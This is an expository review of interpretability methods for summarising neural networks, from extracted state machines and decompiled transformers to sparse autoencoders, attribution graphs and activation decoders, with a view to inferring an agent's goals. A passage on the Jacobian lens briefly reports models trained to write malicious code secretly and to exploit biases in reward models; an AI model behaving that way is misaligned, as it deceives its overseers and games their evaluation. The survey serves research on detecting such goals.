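When MIPS succeeds, its program describes the network's mechanism at the level of the hidden state, because the program's variables correspond to clusters or positions in that state. Within a single step, the formula may differ from what the layers do, since MIPS fits it to the table, not to how the layers produce the table. MIPS also trains its own minimal network for each task, whereas an analyst who wants to know the goal of an existing network would have to start from one that wasn't trained to be minimal. The tasks are calculations such as sums and parities, so the networks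 had no goals for MIPS to find.

### State machines from questions and counterexamples

A state machine has a fixed number of states and a rule for which state comes next after each input. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) extracts one from a recurrent network that accepts or rejects sequences of symbols. It uses L*, an algorithm published by Dana Angluin in 1987 that learns a state machine by asking a teacher two kinds of question. The first is whether a given sequence should be accepted, which can be answered by running the network. The second is whether the machine L* has built so far is correct and, if not, what is a sequence it gets wrong.

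The second question is hard because the network and the machine could differ on any of infinitely many sequences. Weiss and colleagues therefore build another, rougher machine by dividing the network's possible hidden states into regions and treating each region as one state. They start with a single region. When the two machines give different answers for a sequence, running the network on it shows which is wrong. If the L* machine is wrong, the researchers give L* the sequence as a counterexample. If the rough machine is wrong, they split one of its regions. They repeat this until the machines agree or time runs out.

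One network was trained to accept sequences in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. The first machines that L* produced could follow only shallow nesting, and each counterexample added one more level. Then the method found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training sequences correctly. Another network correctly classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples of simple email addresses. Within seconds, the method discovered that this network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign, whereas a random search found nothing in 400 seconds.

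This is encouraging for goal extraction because the search found the network's mistakes without anyone specifying what kind to look for. In the maze experiment, somebody had to guess that the difference between the cheese and the corner might matter. However, a person still has to recognise the network's mistakes as mistakes, and short strings of symbols are much easier to search than everything an agent might encounter.

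Extraction is fast when the network has learned something simple. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on seven standard languages that need at most five states, and recovered each language in under two seconds. An older method, which splits the range of every number in the hidden state in half, creates 2^50 regions even when the hidden state has only 50 numbers. It often produced machines with over 60,000 states and did not finish in 1,000 seconds. But Weiss and colleagues found that their own method can fail to finish when a network has learned something complicated. For the email network, it proposed a machine with 134 states that did little better than chance on the training examples, and then ran out of time.

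The resulting machine mainly describes the network's behaviour. The network's hidden states help to find errors in it, but L* searches for the smallest machine that accepts the same sequences as the network, regardless of how the network classifies them. Even when the two machines agree, they are not guaranteed to match the network.

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) turns recurrent policies that play games into state machines. The method adds components to a trained policy network to force its memory and observations into a limited set of discrete values, while the rest of the network still uses ordinary numbers. The machine's states are discrete versions of the network's own memory.

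Researchers usually shrink such a machine by merging states that lead to the same behaviour. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, warn that this can merge states with different meanings. Suppose a maze agent had one memory state for "heading for the cheese" and another for "heading for the corner". In mazes with the cheese in the corner, both states would lead to the same moves, so merging them would make the machine smaller but erase the distinction the analyst cares about. Danesh and colleagues start from the unmerged machine and simplify it only in ways that keep the policy's key decision points. They report that, in case studies covering seven Atari games and three control tasks, this revealed things earlier analyses had missed.

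Even a well-simplified state machine specifies only what the agent does next in each state. To find a goal in it, someone has to follow the transitions and notice that they tend to end in the same place.

### Imitating a policy with a tree or a formula

A decision tree maps what an agent observes to an action through a series of tests, such as whether the ball is above the paddle. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) introduced VIPER, a method for training a tree to imitate a network.

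A decision tree fitted only to a recording of the network's play will make mistakes, and these will take it into situations that the recording does not cover. VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records the move the network would make in each situation the tree reaches, adds these situations and moves to the training data, and fits a new tree. It repeats this many times and keeps the best tree.

VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a bad move would be costly. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, gives the weight of a situation s as

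weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected reward from s onwards if the network plays as usual, Q(s, a) is the expected reward if it first takes action a, and the minimum is over all available actions. Suppose the expected reward is 10 in each of two situations. In an open corridor, the worst move would reduce this to 9, so the weight is 1. At the edge of a cliff, the worst move would reduce it to −90, so the weight is 100. The tree can contain only a limited number of questions, and the weighting favours using them on situations near the cliff.

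VIPER's trees are smaller than those of DAGGER, the imitation method it builds on, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that they still do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER's trees can have too many nodes for anyone to work through by hand. Such a tree may be useful to a program that verifies policies, but it is not much use to an analyst looking for a goal.

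VIPER trains a decision tree to imitate the network, using the network's choices and estimates of reward but not its internal computation. If the tree were trained to imitate the maze agent in the training mazes, it might branch on the cheese's location, and an analyst reading it would see a clear goal that the network does not have.

*Using Program Induction to Interpret Transition System Dynamics* (Penkov and Ramamoorthy, 2017) gives the clearest example of a goal in an extracted program. The study recorded a network playing one game of Pong and examined how it moved its paddle when the ball was on the network's side of the screen. A separate detector converted each frame into the positions of the ball and the two paddles. A system called the π-machine then searched for a short program that would make the same moves using only addition, subtraction and scaling.

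The π-machine starts its search with an empty program and repeatedly extends the most promising candidate by replacing one of its inputs with a small calculation. It ranks candidates by their error plus a penalty for complexity, and replaces whichever input most affects the error. It found its best program after 38 rounds, which took about two minutes.

One of the top three programs moves the paddle in proportion to its vertical distance from the ball. Penkov and Ramamoorthy describe it as a controller that minimises that distance, which is a goal in much the same sense as a thermostat's. The best program is almost the same but gives slightly more weight to the paddle's position than to the ball's, which they interpret as damping the paddle's motion.

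Staying level with the ball is presumably a means of winning points, but the program contains nothing about points. It can also refer only to the positions that the researchers chose to supply. When the program played 100 games, it scored 11.1 on average, compared with 18.9 for a network of the same kind and 9.3 for a human. Penkov and Ramamoorthy attribute the gap to visual details that the detector leaves out. That is plausible, but it makes the program at best an incomplete account of what the network does, and the researchers did not test whether the network calculates the distance at all.

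### Decompiling transformers

Most current language models are transformers, which, unlike recurrent networks, process all the positions in a sequence together. In each layer, several attention heads let every position gather information from earlier ones, and then a small network transforms the result at each position separately. "Thinking Like Transformers", a 2021 paper by the team that ran the bracket experiment, introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror these steps.

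Converting programs into transformers has turned out to be easier than the reverse. A 2023 compiler called Tracr converts a RASP program into a transformer that runs it, which gives researchers networks whose correct description they already know. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes two collections for this purpose, one with 121 programs and one with 86. Several groups have tried to recover the programs from Tracr's transformers, but these transformers contain only the parts the program needs, so a method that works on them may not work on a trained network. Other groups, including two in 2025 and 2026, have trained modified transformers designed to be easy to convert into programs.

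In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first rewrite an ordinary trained transformer as a program in their own version of RASP, with separate variables for every path that information can take through the layers. The rewriting is exact, provided that layer normalisation, a rescaling step, can be replaced by one that always rescales by the same amount.

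The number of paths grows very quickly with depth. One of their transformers, which finds the most frequent character in a string, has one layer with four attention heads, and its program is 56 lines long. Another transformer for the same task has four layers with four heads each, and its full program would be 16,201,616 lines long. The researchers avoid writing out the full program by pruning in stages, removing whatever has little effect on the network's answers. Where they can, they also replace the remaining tables of numbers with named operations such as "find the same symbol" or "look one position back".

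Both programs shrank to the same three lines, which calculate how often each character has appeared, use the frequencies as scores and turn the scores into a prediction. Assuming the usual proportions, the larger transformer has about three million weights in its layers, roughly as many as the maze network. A network of that size can evidently have a very short description if what it has learned is simple.

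Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 28 tasks, using one to four layers and activations 16 to 256 numbers wide. The training sequences had up to 50 symbols, and the test sequences had up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program gave exactly the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. The table gives the results for the best network on each task.

| Type of task | Tasks | Network also handles longer sequences | Successfully decompiled |
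|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting and copying | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 17 | 14 | 9 |

All 17 successes were networks that could handle longer sequences than they had seen in training. The researchers had expected this, because earlier work suggested that transformers generalise to longer sequences on tasks that have short RASP programs. The five exceptions among the formal languages were networks whose layer normalisation could not be simplified. Success can vary even within one family of tasks, as the method worked for brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 levels deep but not for 3.

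A network can also perform well without having a short program. Six of the transformers were almost perfect on sequences of the length they were trained on, but failed on longer ones. The researchers could decompile three of these six when they tried to match them only on the shorter sequences. For the other three, simplifying the layer normalisation still eliminated nearly all agreement with the original network.

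Another of their experiments helps explain why it is worth summarising a network before looking for its goal. They trained ten transformers to find the most frequent character, changing only the random starting point. Pruning gave seven different wiring diagrams, but all ten ended up with the same program. Programs like these would remove much, though not always all, of the variation in raw weights that may have defeated Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers. For example, nine out of ten transformers that copied a string backwards could be decompiled, and those nine produced four different programs.

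Of the methods for small networks, this one has the strongest claim to describe the mechanism of an already trained network. Each line of the initial program corresponds to something in the transformer, and the pruning tests the effect of removing parts. The claim weakens a little during simplification, when the method refits some of the parts, and the final test compares only the answers. A program that passes could still be wrong on one input in ten. This may not matter for sorting, but an agent that only rarely pursued an unusual goal could behave quite differently from its program when it did.

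*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) describes a method that learns programs in a restricted form of RASP from examples of sequences to accept and reject. The programs are not tied to a transformer's mechanism, but the method can automatically prove things about them, which no algorithm can do for transformers in general. An analyst could use such a program as a stand-in for a transformer and prove that the program never produces a certain output, but the proof would apply to the transformer only as far as the two agree.

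None of the decompiled transformers was an agent, so it is still unclear what a goal would look like in one of these programs. Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, because its training data is too varied, but they think it more plausible that language models contain short programs for particular tasks. The program they extracted for copying a string finds the last place where the current symbol appeared and repeats whatever came next. Other researchers have found attention heads in real language models that do the same thing.

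## Summarising large language models

Nobody has turned a whole large language model into a short program, but researchers have methods for describing one layer, one output or a few of the concepts a model is using at a given moment. Like the methods for small networks, these mostly come from research that was not about goals.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a long list of activations, and every layer reads from this list and adds to its values.

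| Kind of summary | What it consists of | A large model it has reached | How much of that model it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The features active in a layer | GPT-4 | One layer |
| Attribution graph | The features that led to one output | Claude 3.5 Haiku | One output at a time, without the choice of where to attend |
| Parameter decomposition | Simple parts of the weights | Qwen3.5-27B | One weight matrix |
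| Decoder that answers in words | Answers to questions | Llama-3.1-8B | One layer's activations |
| J-space | A short list of words | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At most 10% of the variation in activations |

### Dictionaries of features

A single activation in a language model rarely has one meaning. Models seem to represent more concepts than they have activations, by giving each concept a pattern across many activations and letting the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a layer's activations, x, as a much longer list of features, z, nearly all of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from z. Training minimises

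‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt version. The first term measures the error, the second pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between them. An analyst can then look at the texts that activate a feature and label it, for example as "the Golden Gate Bridge".

Using few features at a time doesn't guarantee a good description. In the extreme case, the dictionary could have a separate feature for every text in the data. Only one feature would ever be active, but the dictionary would just be a list of examples. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, suggest counting bits instead. Imagine sending a layer's activations to somebody who already has the dictionary. For each active feature, the message must specify which of the D features it is, which takes log₂ D bits, and how active it is, which takes B bits. If L₀ features are active,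 the message needs at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

The table applies this to one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with 7 bits for each number.

| What the message contains | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| 65 active features out of 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| One feature out of one for every possible 128-token text | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

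(Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.) The autoencoder's message is about a quarter as long as the raw activations, but it accounts for only 93% of their variance.

The calculation leaves out the dictionary, which adds a negligible amount to each message when enough messages share it. But this dictionary contains 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers. Dictionaries of this size for all 12 of GPT-2's layers would contain 230 million, compared with about 124 million parameters in GPT-2 itself. A sparse autoencoder therefore gives a short description of what a network is doing at a particular moment, but not of the network itself.

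Counting bits also affects which features the dictionary should contain. Suppose a network for mazes represents "cheese ahead" and "corner ahead", each of which is true half the time, independently of the other. With one feature for each, one feature is active on average, and the two take two bits to describe. An autoencoder could instead learn three features, for "only cheese", "only corner" and "both". On average only 0.75 of these are active, so a penalty on active features favours them. But they take 2.4 bits to describe, so counting bits favours the original two.

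But if the cheese is always in the corner, a single feature for "both" takes one bit instead of the two that separate features need. The shortest description of the activations in those mazes would therefore merge the two concepts, just as simplifying a state machine can merge states with different meanings.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the approach on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders with the same reconstruction error. The densest ones had features for tiny fragments of digits, and the sparsest had features resembling whole digits. The one with the shortest description learned pen strokes, which seem a sensible way to describe handwriting.

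Reconstruction is still poor on large models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing a single layer of GPT-4 using an autoencoder with 16 million features made the model perform no better than it had after 10% of its training.

Even a perfect list of active features would mostly cover topics and facts. A feature for poison could be active in a model that is helping a poisoner and in one that is about to refuse. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst has to know how the model uses the feature.

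### Tracing one output

An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce a particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. They start with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns sparse features that together imitate the model's MLPs, the small networks that transform the activations at each position. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

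They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model, and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest transcoder for the small model replaced all its MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts. (They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so as to leave out the easy ones.)

That is too inaccurate for studying an individual prompt, so the researchers make a special version of the replacement for each one. They keep the original model's attention patterns, which determine the positions each attention head draws information from, and add a correction wherever the transcoder makes an error. The outputs then match exactly. With the attention patterns fixed, a feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

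contribution = activation of the first feature × weight of the connection

For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the next feature. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, active features, corrections and possible outputs, and each arrow between them represents a contribution.

In one example, the model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for writing their first letters in the right positions. Those features activated a feature for outputting "DAG". "National" had little effect in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this word mainly influences where the model attends, which the graph treats as fixed.

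For many prompts, where the model attends is the most important part of the computation, and a graph that leaves it out is useless. The team later developed a way to trace this too. Knowledge Atlas, a website of research notes, reports that the original method gives satisfying insight for only about 25% of prompts. This figure is second-hand and based on subjective judgement, but it suggests that an analyst should expect most graphs to be unsatisfying.

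Even for a short prompt, the graph describing a model's choice of a single token can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes, with a 20% drop in the share of the behaviour explained, but the pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

The corrections guarantee the match with the original outputs, so the match is not evidence that the graph is faithful. The researchers therefore changed features in the original model and checked whether other features and the output responded as the graph predicted. The responses generally matched the predictions, at least qualitatively, with some deviations.

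The feature for saying "DAG" is a goal only in a weak sense. A goal in the usual sense affects choices across many situations, so an analyst would have to compare many graphs to find one. It would be more efficient to read the transcoder connections that are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues used these connections to explain how a model adds small numbers, but found them often harder to interpret than individual graphs, because unrelated features interfere with one another.

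### Splitting the weights

Autoencoders and transcoders are new networks built to imitate parts of the original network, so it can be hard to relate their features to the original network's weights. Parameter decomposition instead splits those weights into parts. For example, the weights (3, 4, 2) might be split into (3, 0, 2), which the network needs only for French text, and (0, 4, 0), which it needs only for computer code.

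There are many ways to split a network's weights into parts. Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, look for the parts that minimise the total description length of the network's behaviour on each input. In practice, the parts must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each part should be simple.

Their method is expensive because every part is as long as the whole network, so a thousand parts need a thousand times the memory. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, use much smaller parts. They split each weight matrix W into a sum of matrices of the simplest kind:

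W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part reads a pattern v from the activations and writes a pattern u in response. A 768 × 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but each part can be described with only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers.

To find out which parts the network needs for a given input, they train an auxiliary function to give each part an importance g between 0 and 1. Then they multiply each part by a random number between g and 1, run the network, and penalise any change in its output. A part with g = 1 stays intact, while a part with g = 0 may be removed partly or completely. Another penalty keeps g low, so the function has to identify the parts that the network can do without.

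The network's output must stay the same when any combination of the unimportant parts is removed. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important. Without this rule, a decomposition could consist of a separate part for every training text, each designed only to give the right output for that text. It would be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. The random multipliers prevent this because they leave the parts for other texts partly active, which disrupts the output.

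Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested this only on toy networks. VPD, a 2026 method by Bushnaq and colleagues, adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of removals. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, decomposing all the weight matrices except those that convert tokens to activations and back. The decomposed matrices contain about 28 million parameters. The decomposition uses about 10,000 parts, of which the model needs an average of 205 at each token.

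The full set of parts takes between 15 and 38 million numbers to write down, so it is not much shorter than the original weights and may be longer. But the 205 parts for a particular token take fewer than 800,000 numbers, less than 3% of the original. As with the autoencoder, the description is short only when it covers a single input.

The next table compares the original model with versions built from the parts. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. The last column shows what share of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

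| Version of the model | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant parts randomly reduced | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The short description thus loses much of what the model learned in the later stages of training. When the adversary searched for harmful removals for 20 steps, the difference between the two models' output probabilities, measured by KL divergence, was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40. So removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts completely changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues want the method to be more robust than this, but they don't know how robust it needs to be, and they argue that demanding perfect robustness could rule out good short descriptions.

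Encouragingly, the number of parts used does not seem to depend much on the researchers' settings. When they varied the number available by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). Transcoders, by contrast, used more features when given larger dictionaries.

Many of the parts have recognisable roles. One responds to the word "it", another to forms of "to be", and a pair directs attention to recent tokens across several attention heads. The researchers also changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing a single part. These roles are all linguistic, and a small model that only predicts text may have no goals worth finding.

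Newer methods work on larger models, but only one matrix at a time. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) link each part of a matrix to a feature of the activations, so that the part is used exactly when the feature is active. They also train the parts to reproduce the matrix's output, which is easier than learning from a deep model's final output.

To test whether the parts are interpretable, they asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five texts, four that activate a part and one that does not. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, it picked correctly 62% of the time with their parts and 20% with VPD's, which is no better than guessing. The largest model they tested was Qwen-3-8B, in which they decomposed one of roughly 250 weight matrices.

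In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues replace a matrix with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each part then has only a few connections, and there is no auxiliary network to train. This worked on single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but they replaced all the attention and MLP matrices only in GPT-2 Small, with some further training to stop the errors from accumulating.

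Bushnaq et al. and Cao et al. both suggest decomposing only the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, but leave this to future work. This might be more useful for goal extraction than decomposing the whole model, since a developer who suspects that fine-tuning introduced a bad goal could look only at what changed.

### Answers in words

Another approach is to train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) studies such models. The oracle receives the activations along with a question, and both the question and its answer are in ordinary language.

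The training combines conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text before or after the tokens the activations came from. The last task needs no human labels. Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles trained on narrow tasks could handle quite different questions, and that adding more kinds of training data consistently improved them.

An oracle can answer a question about a goal directly. In one example, a model had learned to play Taboo and had to get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the game and the secret word. A separate summary could still be useful, because the oracle's reasoning is hidden in another large network, so an analyst cannot easily check where the answer came from.

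*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may achieve such results by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from the text alone. If the Taboo player has just mentioned leaves and branches, anyone reading its words could guess "tree". A correct answer is then weak evidence that the oracle can read goals. Such an oracle could also attribute an invented goal to a model by giving the most natural explanation of the text when the model's actual reason is different.

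The paper also criticises the usual conversational data and the text-prediction task. It proposes better conversations, activations from several layers and tokens, and training on text the model itself wrote. It suggests that the largest improvements will probably require a better task that needs no labels.

Predictive concept decoders turn a model's activations into a short list of concepts that people can inspect, then use that list to answer questions about the model. Huang, Choi and colleagues built one for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025). An encoder reads the activations about halfway through the model and selects 16 of 32,768 concepts at each token. A decoder, which is a modified copy of Llama, receives only these concepts and the question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful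 for many questions.

At 7 bits per number, as in the GPT-2 example, the 16 concepts need 16 × (7 + 15) = 352 bits per token, while the 4,096 activations they replace would need 28,672 bits. By this measure the list is more than 80 times shorter, although it covers only one layer.

The encoder and decoder first learn together from web text. Llama reads 32 tokens, the encoder summarises Llama's activations on the last 16, and the decoder uses that summary to predict the next 16. The decoder then learns to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as whether the user has a job. This training left out gender and age. When tested on them, a decoder that had trained on enough web text was about as accurate as one that could see all the activations. But on some more complicated tasks, limiting the decoder to the encoder's summary made it less accurate.

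Readers can use the list to check an answer, but the concepts' labels can mislead. When Llama assumed that a user was male, the relevant concepts included ones labelled "Jeff" and "Luis", though neither name appeared in the conversation. An automatic procedure wrote the labels from example texts, and it may have named only part of a broader concept.

In another case, Llama refused a harmful request and cited the user's safety, whereas the decoder cited legal liability. Concepts related to liability were active, so the researchers suggest that these concepts may have influenced the refusal. This is more relevant to goals than a guess about the user's gender. But the decoder bases its answers on the list of concepts, so their agreement is not independent evidence. To find out whether liability mattered, one would have to remove the concept from Llama's activations and see whether Llama still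 refused for the same reason.

### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, obtain words from activations without training a decoder. They measure how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect the final layer, at the current token and at later ones. Averaging this effect over many tokens and a thousand prompts gives a matrix, J. They can then estimate which words the activations h make the model more likely to say at some point:

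scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here W is the model's matrix for converting final activations into scores for tokens, norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves a general tendency to produce a word. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens. J-space is their term for the activations that can be described by a small number of these word patterns, usually at most 25.

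They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, with some experiments on other Claude models. In one experiment, they told a model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" in successive layers, while the model output only the sentence.

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. The researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it, then tried to make it name a different one by editing its activations. When they changed only the part of the concept inside the J-space, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for an equally large change to the rest of the concept. When they suppressed the J-space entirely, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at complex reasoning. Anthropic, where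 the work took place, says that most of what a language model does, including grammar and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space.

The lens is also mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and its basic form covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

Some of the words look much more like intentions than topics. The lens showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biases in the models that scored its answers. But a list of words has no grammar, so "trick" could mean that the model intends to trick somebody, that it suspects somebody of tricking it, or that it has noticed a trick in the text.

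A concept's presence does not mean the model is trying to do anything with it either. When the researchers told a model to ignore a concept, the concept appeared in the J-space less often than when they told the model to think about it, but more often than when they gave no instruction. Just mentioning a concept could have almost as strong an effect as asking the model to concentrate on it.

Concepts can also affect the output without appearing in the J-space. When the researchers gave a model a passage in the past tense and asked it to predict the next word, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When they instead asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. The model used the tense in both cases, but the word entered the J-space only when the model had to name it. A goal that a model pursued as automatically as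 it follows grammar might therefore never appear there, even if it influenced everything the model wrote.

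## What a summary costs to compute

Summarising a network before looking for its goals makes sense only if it saves work overall. The condition is

cost of the summary + cost of inferring the goal from it < cost of inferring the goal from the raw network

In the earlier example, replacing 40 components with 20 cut the time needed to check every subset from about 305 hours (13 days) to one second. The summary is therefore worth making if it takes less than 305 hours to produce. If it takes ten hours, the analyst saves 295 hours.

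The answer changes if the raw network can be searched more easily. An analyst who could test the 40 components one at a time would finish almost instantly, so no summary would be worth making.

A summary can also answer more than one question. Suppose it takes 1,000 hours of computing to produce, and each question then takes one hour to answer from the summary or 11 hours from the raw network. The time saved on each question adds up to the time spent on the summary after 100 questions. But a developer who keeps training the model may need a new summary before then.

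Nobody seems to have measured all three compute requirements for a large network. Most of the evidence is about how much compute the summary takes, and much of it concerns circuits.

### How hard the search can get

Adolfi and colleagues analyze many questions about circuits and prove that several are NP-hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a huge class of other problems, such as timetabling, for which nobody has found one. "Fast" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem for which a proposed answer can be checked quickly.

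| What the analyst wants | For given inputs | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of at most k neurons that reproduces the network's output on its own | NP-complete | Believed to be harder than NP-complete |
| At most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons that overlap with every circuit able to reproduce the output | NP-hard | NP-hard |
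| A circuit of any size that reproduces the output, and one neuron it cannot do without | Fast | Unknown |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs but not to another | Fast | Unknown |

The last column matters most for inferring goals, because a circuit that reproduces the maze agent's moves in a few chosen mazes may not predict what the agent does when the cheese is somewhere unusual. In the top row, covering every input makes the problem harder because even checking a proposed circuit requires ruling out disagreement on every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often turn out not to be.

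The researchers proved that the problem in the top row remains intractable even if quantities that may be small in practice are all small, namely the number of layers, inputs and outputs in the network, the size of its weights, and the size of the circuit. Accepting a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest one does not help, and neither does using methods that are allowed to fail occasionally.

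An analyst can find a working circuit quickly if it doesn't have to be free of unnecessary neurons. The full network works and an empty one does not, so if the analyst removes neurons in a fixed order, at some point the next removal must break it. To find such a point, the analyst can remove half the neurons, then remove more if the network still works or put some back if it doesn't, halving the range each time. With 32,768 neurons, this takes only 15 tests. The search yields a working circuit and identifies one neuron it needs, but the circuit may contain many others it does not need.

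*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a toy network to distinguish several meanings of "minimal". The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its six components compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁⊕x₂, x₁⊕x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is XOR, and its output is the XOR of all six. Anything XORed with itself gives 0, so the two copies of x₁ cancel, as do the two copies of x₁⊕x₂, and the output is always x₂. The table adapts this example.

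| Requirement | A circuit that meets it | Tests needed for N components |
|---|---|---|
| It needs at least one of its components | All six | About log₂ N |
| Removing any one component breaks it | x₂, x₁, x₁ | Up to about N² |
| Removing any group of components breaks it | x₁, x₁⊕x₂ | No fast general method known |
| No smaller circuit works | x₂ | No fast general method known |

The circuit in the third row has no unnecessary components, yet its output appears to depend on x₁. It is easy to see here that x₁ cancels, but in a circuit with hundreds of components, an analyst might miss this and conclude that the network's output depends on something that actually has no effect on it.

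These results may not apply to the networks people train. NP-hardness only rules out a method that is fast on every possible problem, and schools manage to produce timetables even though timetabling is NP-hard in general. The proofs rely on networks constructed to encode difficult puzzles, whereas training may produce networks whose structure makes the problems easier, such as networks with many circuits that do the same job. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They also point out that the NP-complete problems can be translated into a standard logic problem for which good practical software exists.

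Another reason for caution about applying the proofs is that they mostly require a circuit to match the network's output exactly, and they consider only circuits made of the network's own neurons. A summary can tolerate some error and can use new variables, as the decompiled transformer programs do. The proofs therefore don't show whether producing such a summary is hard or easy.

### Removing connections one at a time

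In practice, researchers use shortcuts. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced one called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They treat GPT-2 Small as a graph whose roughly 32,000 edges carry information between attention heads and MLPs. One of their test cases is how the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17.

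ACDC also needs altered prompts that do not favour any particular completion. It starts at the model's output and works backwards, replacing each edge's value with its value on an altered prompt. If this changes the model's output probabilities by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge from the circuit. For the war example, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

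Testing each edge requires another run of the model on every prompt. With 100 prompts, GPT-2 Small, which has about 32,000 edges, needs about 3.2 million runs, far fewer than the 2^32,000 needed to check every subset of edges. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, count 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a model about 100 times as large. The same procedure would need 388 million runs of the larger model, more than 10,000 times as much computation as for GPT-2 Small.

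ACDC is this fast because it never reconsiders an edge. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this makes it suited to finding circuits with at least one necessary component, rather than minimal circuits. Conmy and colleagues also found that its results depend on the threshold, the altered prompts and, in one case, the order in which it tries the edges. It tends to miss components that work against the behaviour under study, which could be a problem for inferring goals. If an agent is drawn to both the cheese and the corner, a method used only to explain how it reaches the cheese may discard the components that steer it towards the corner, treating them as interference.

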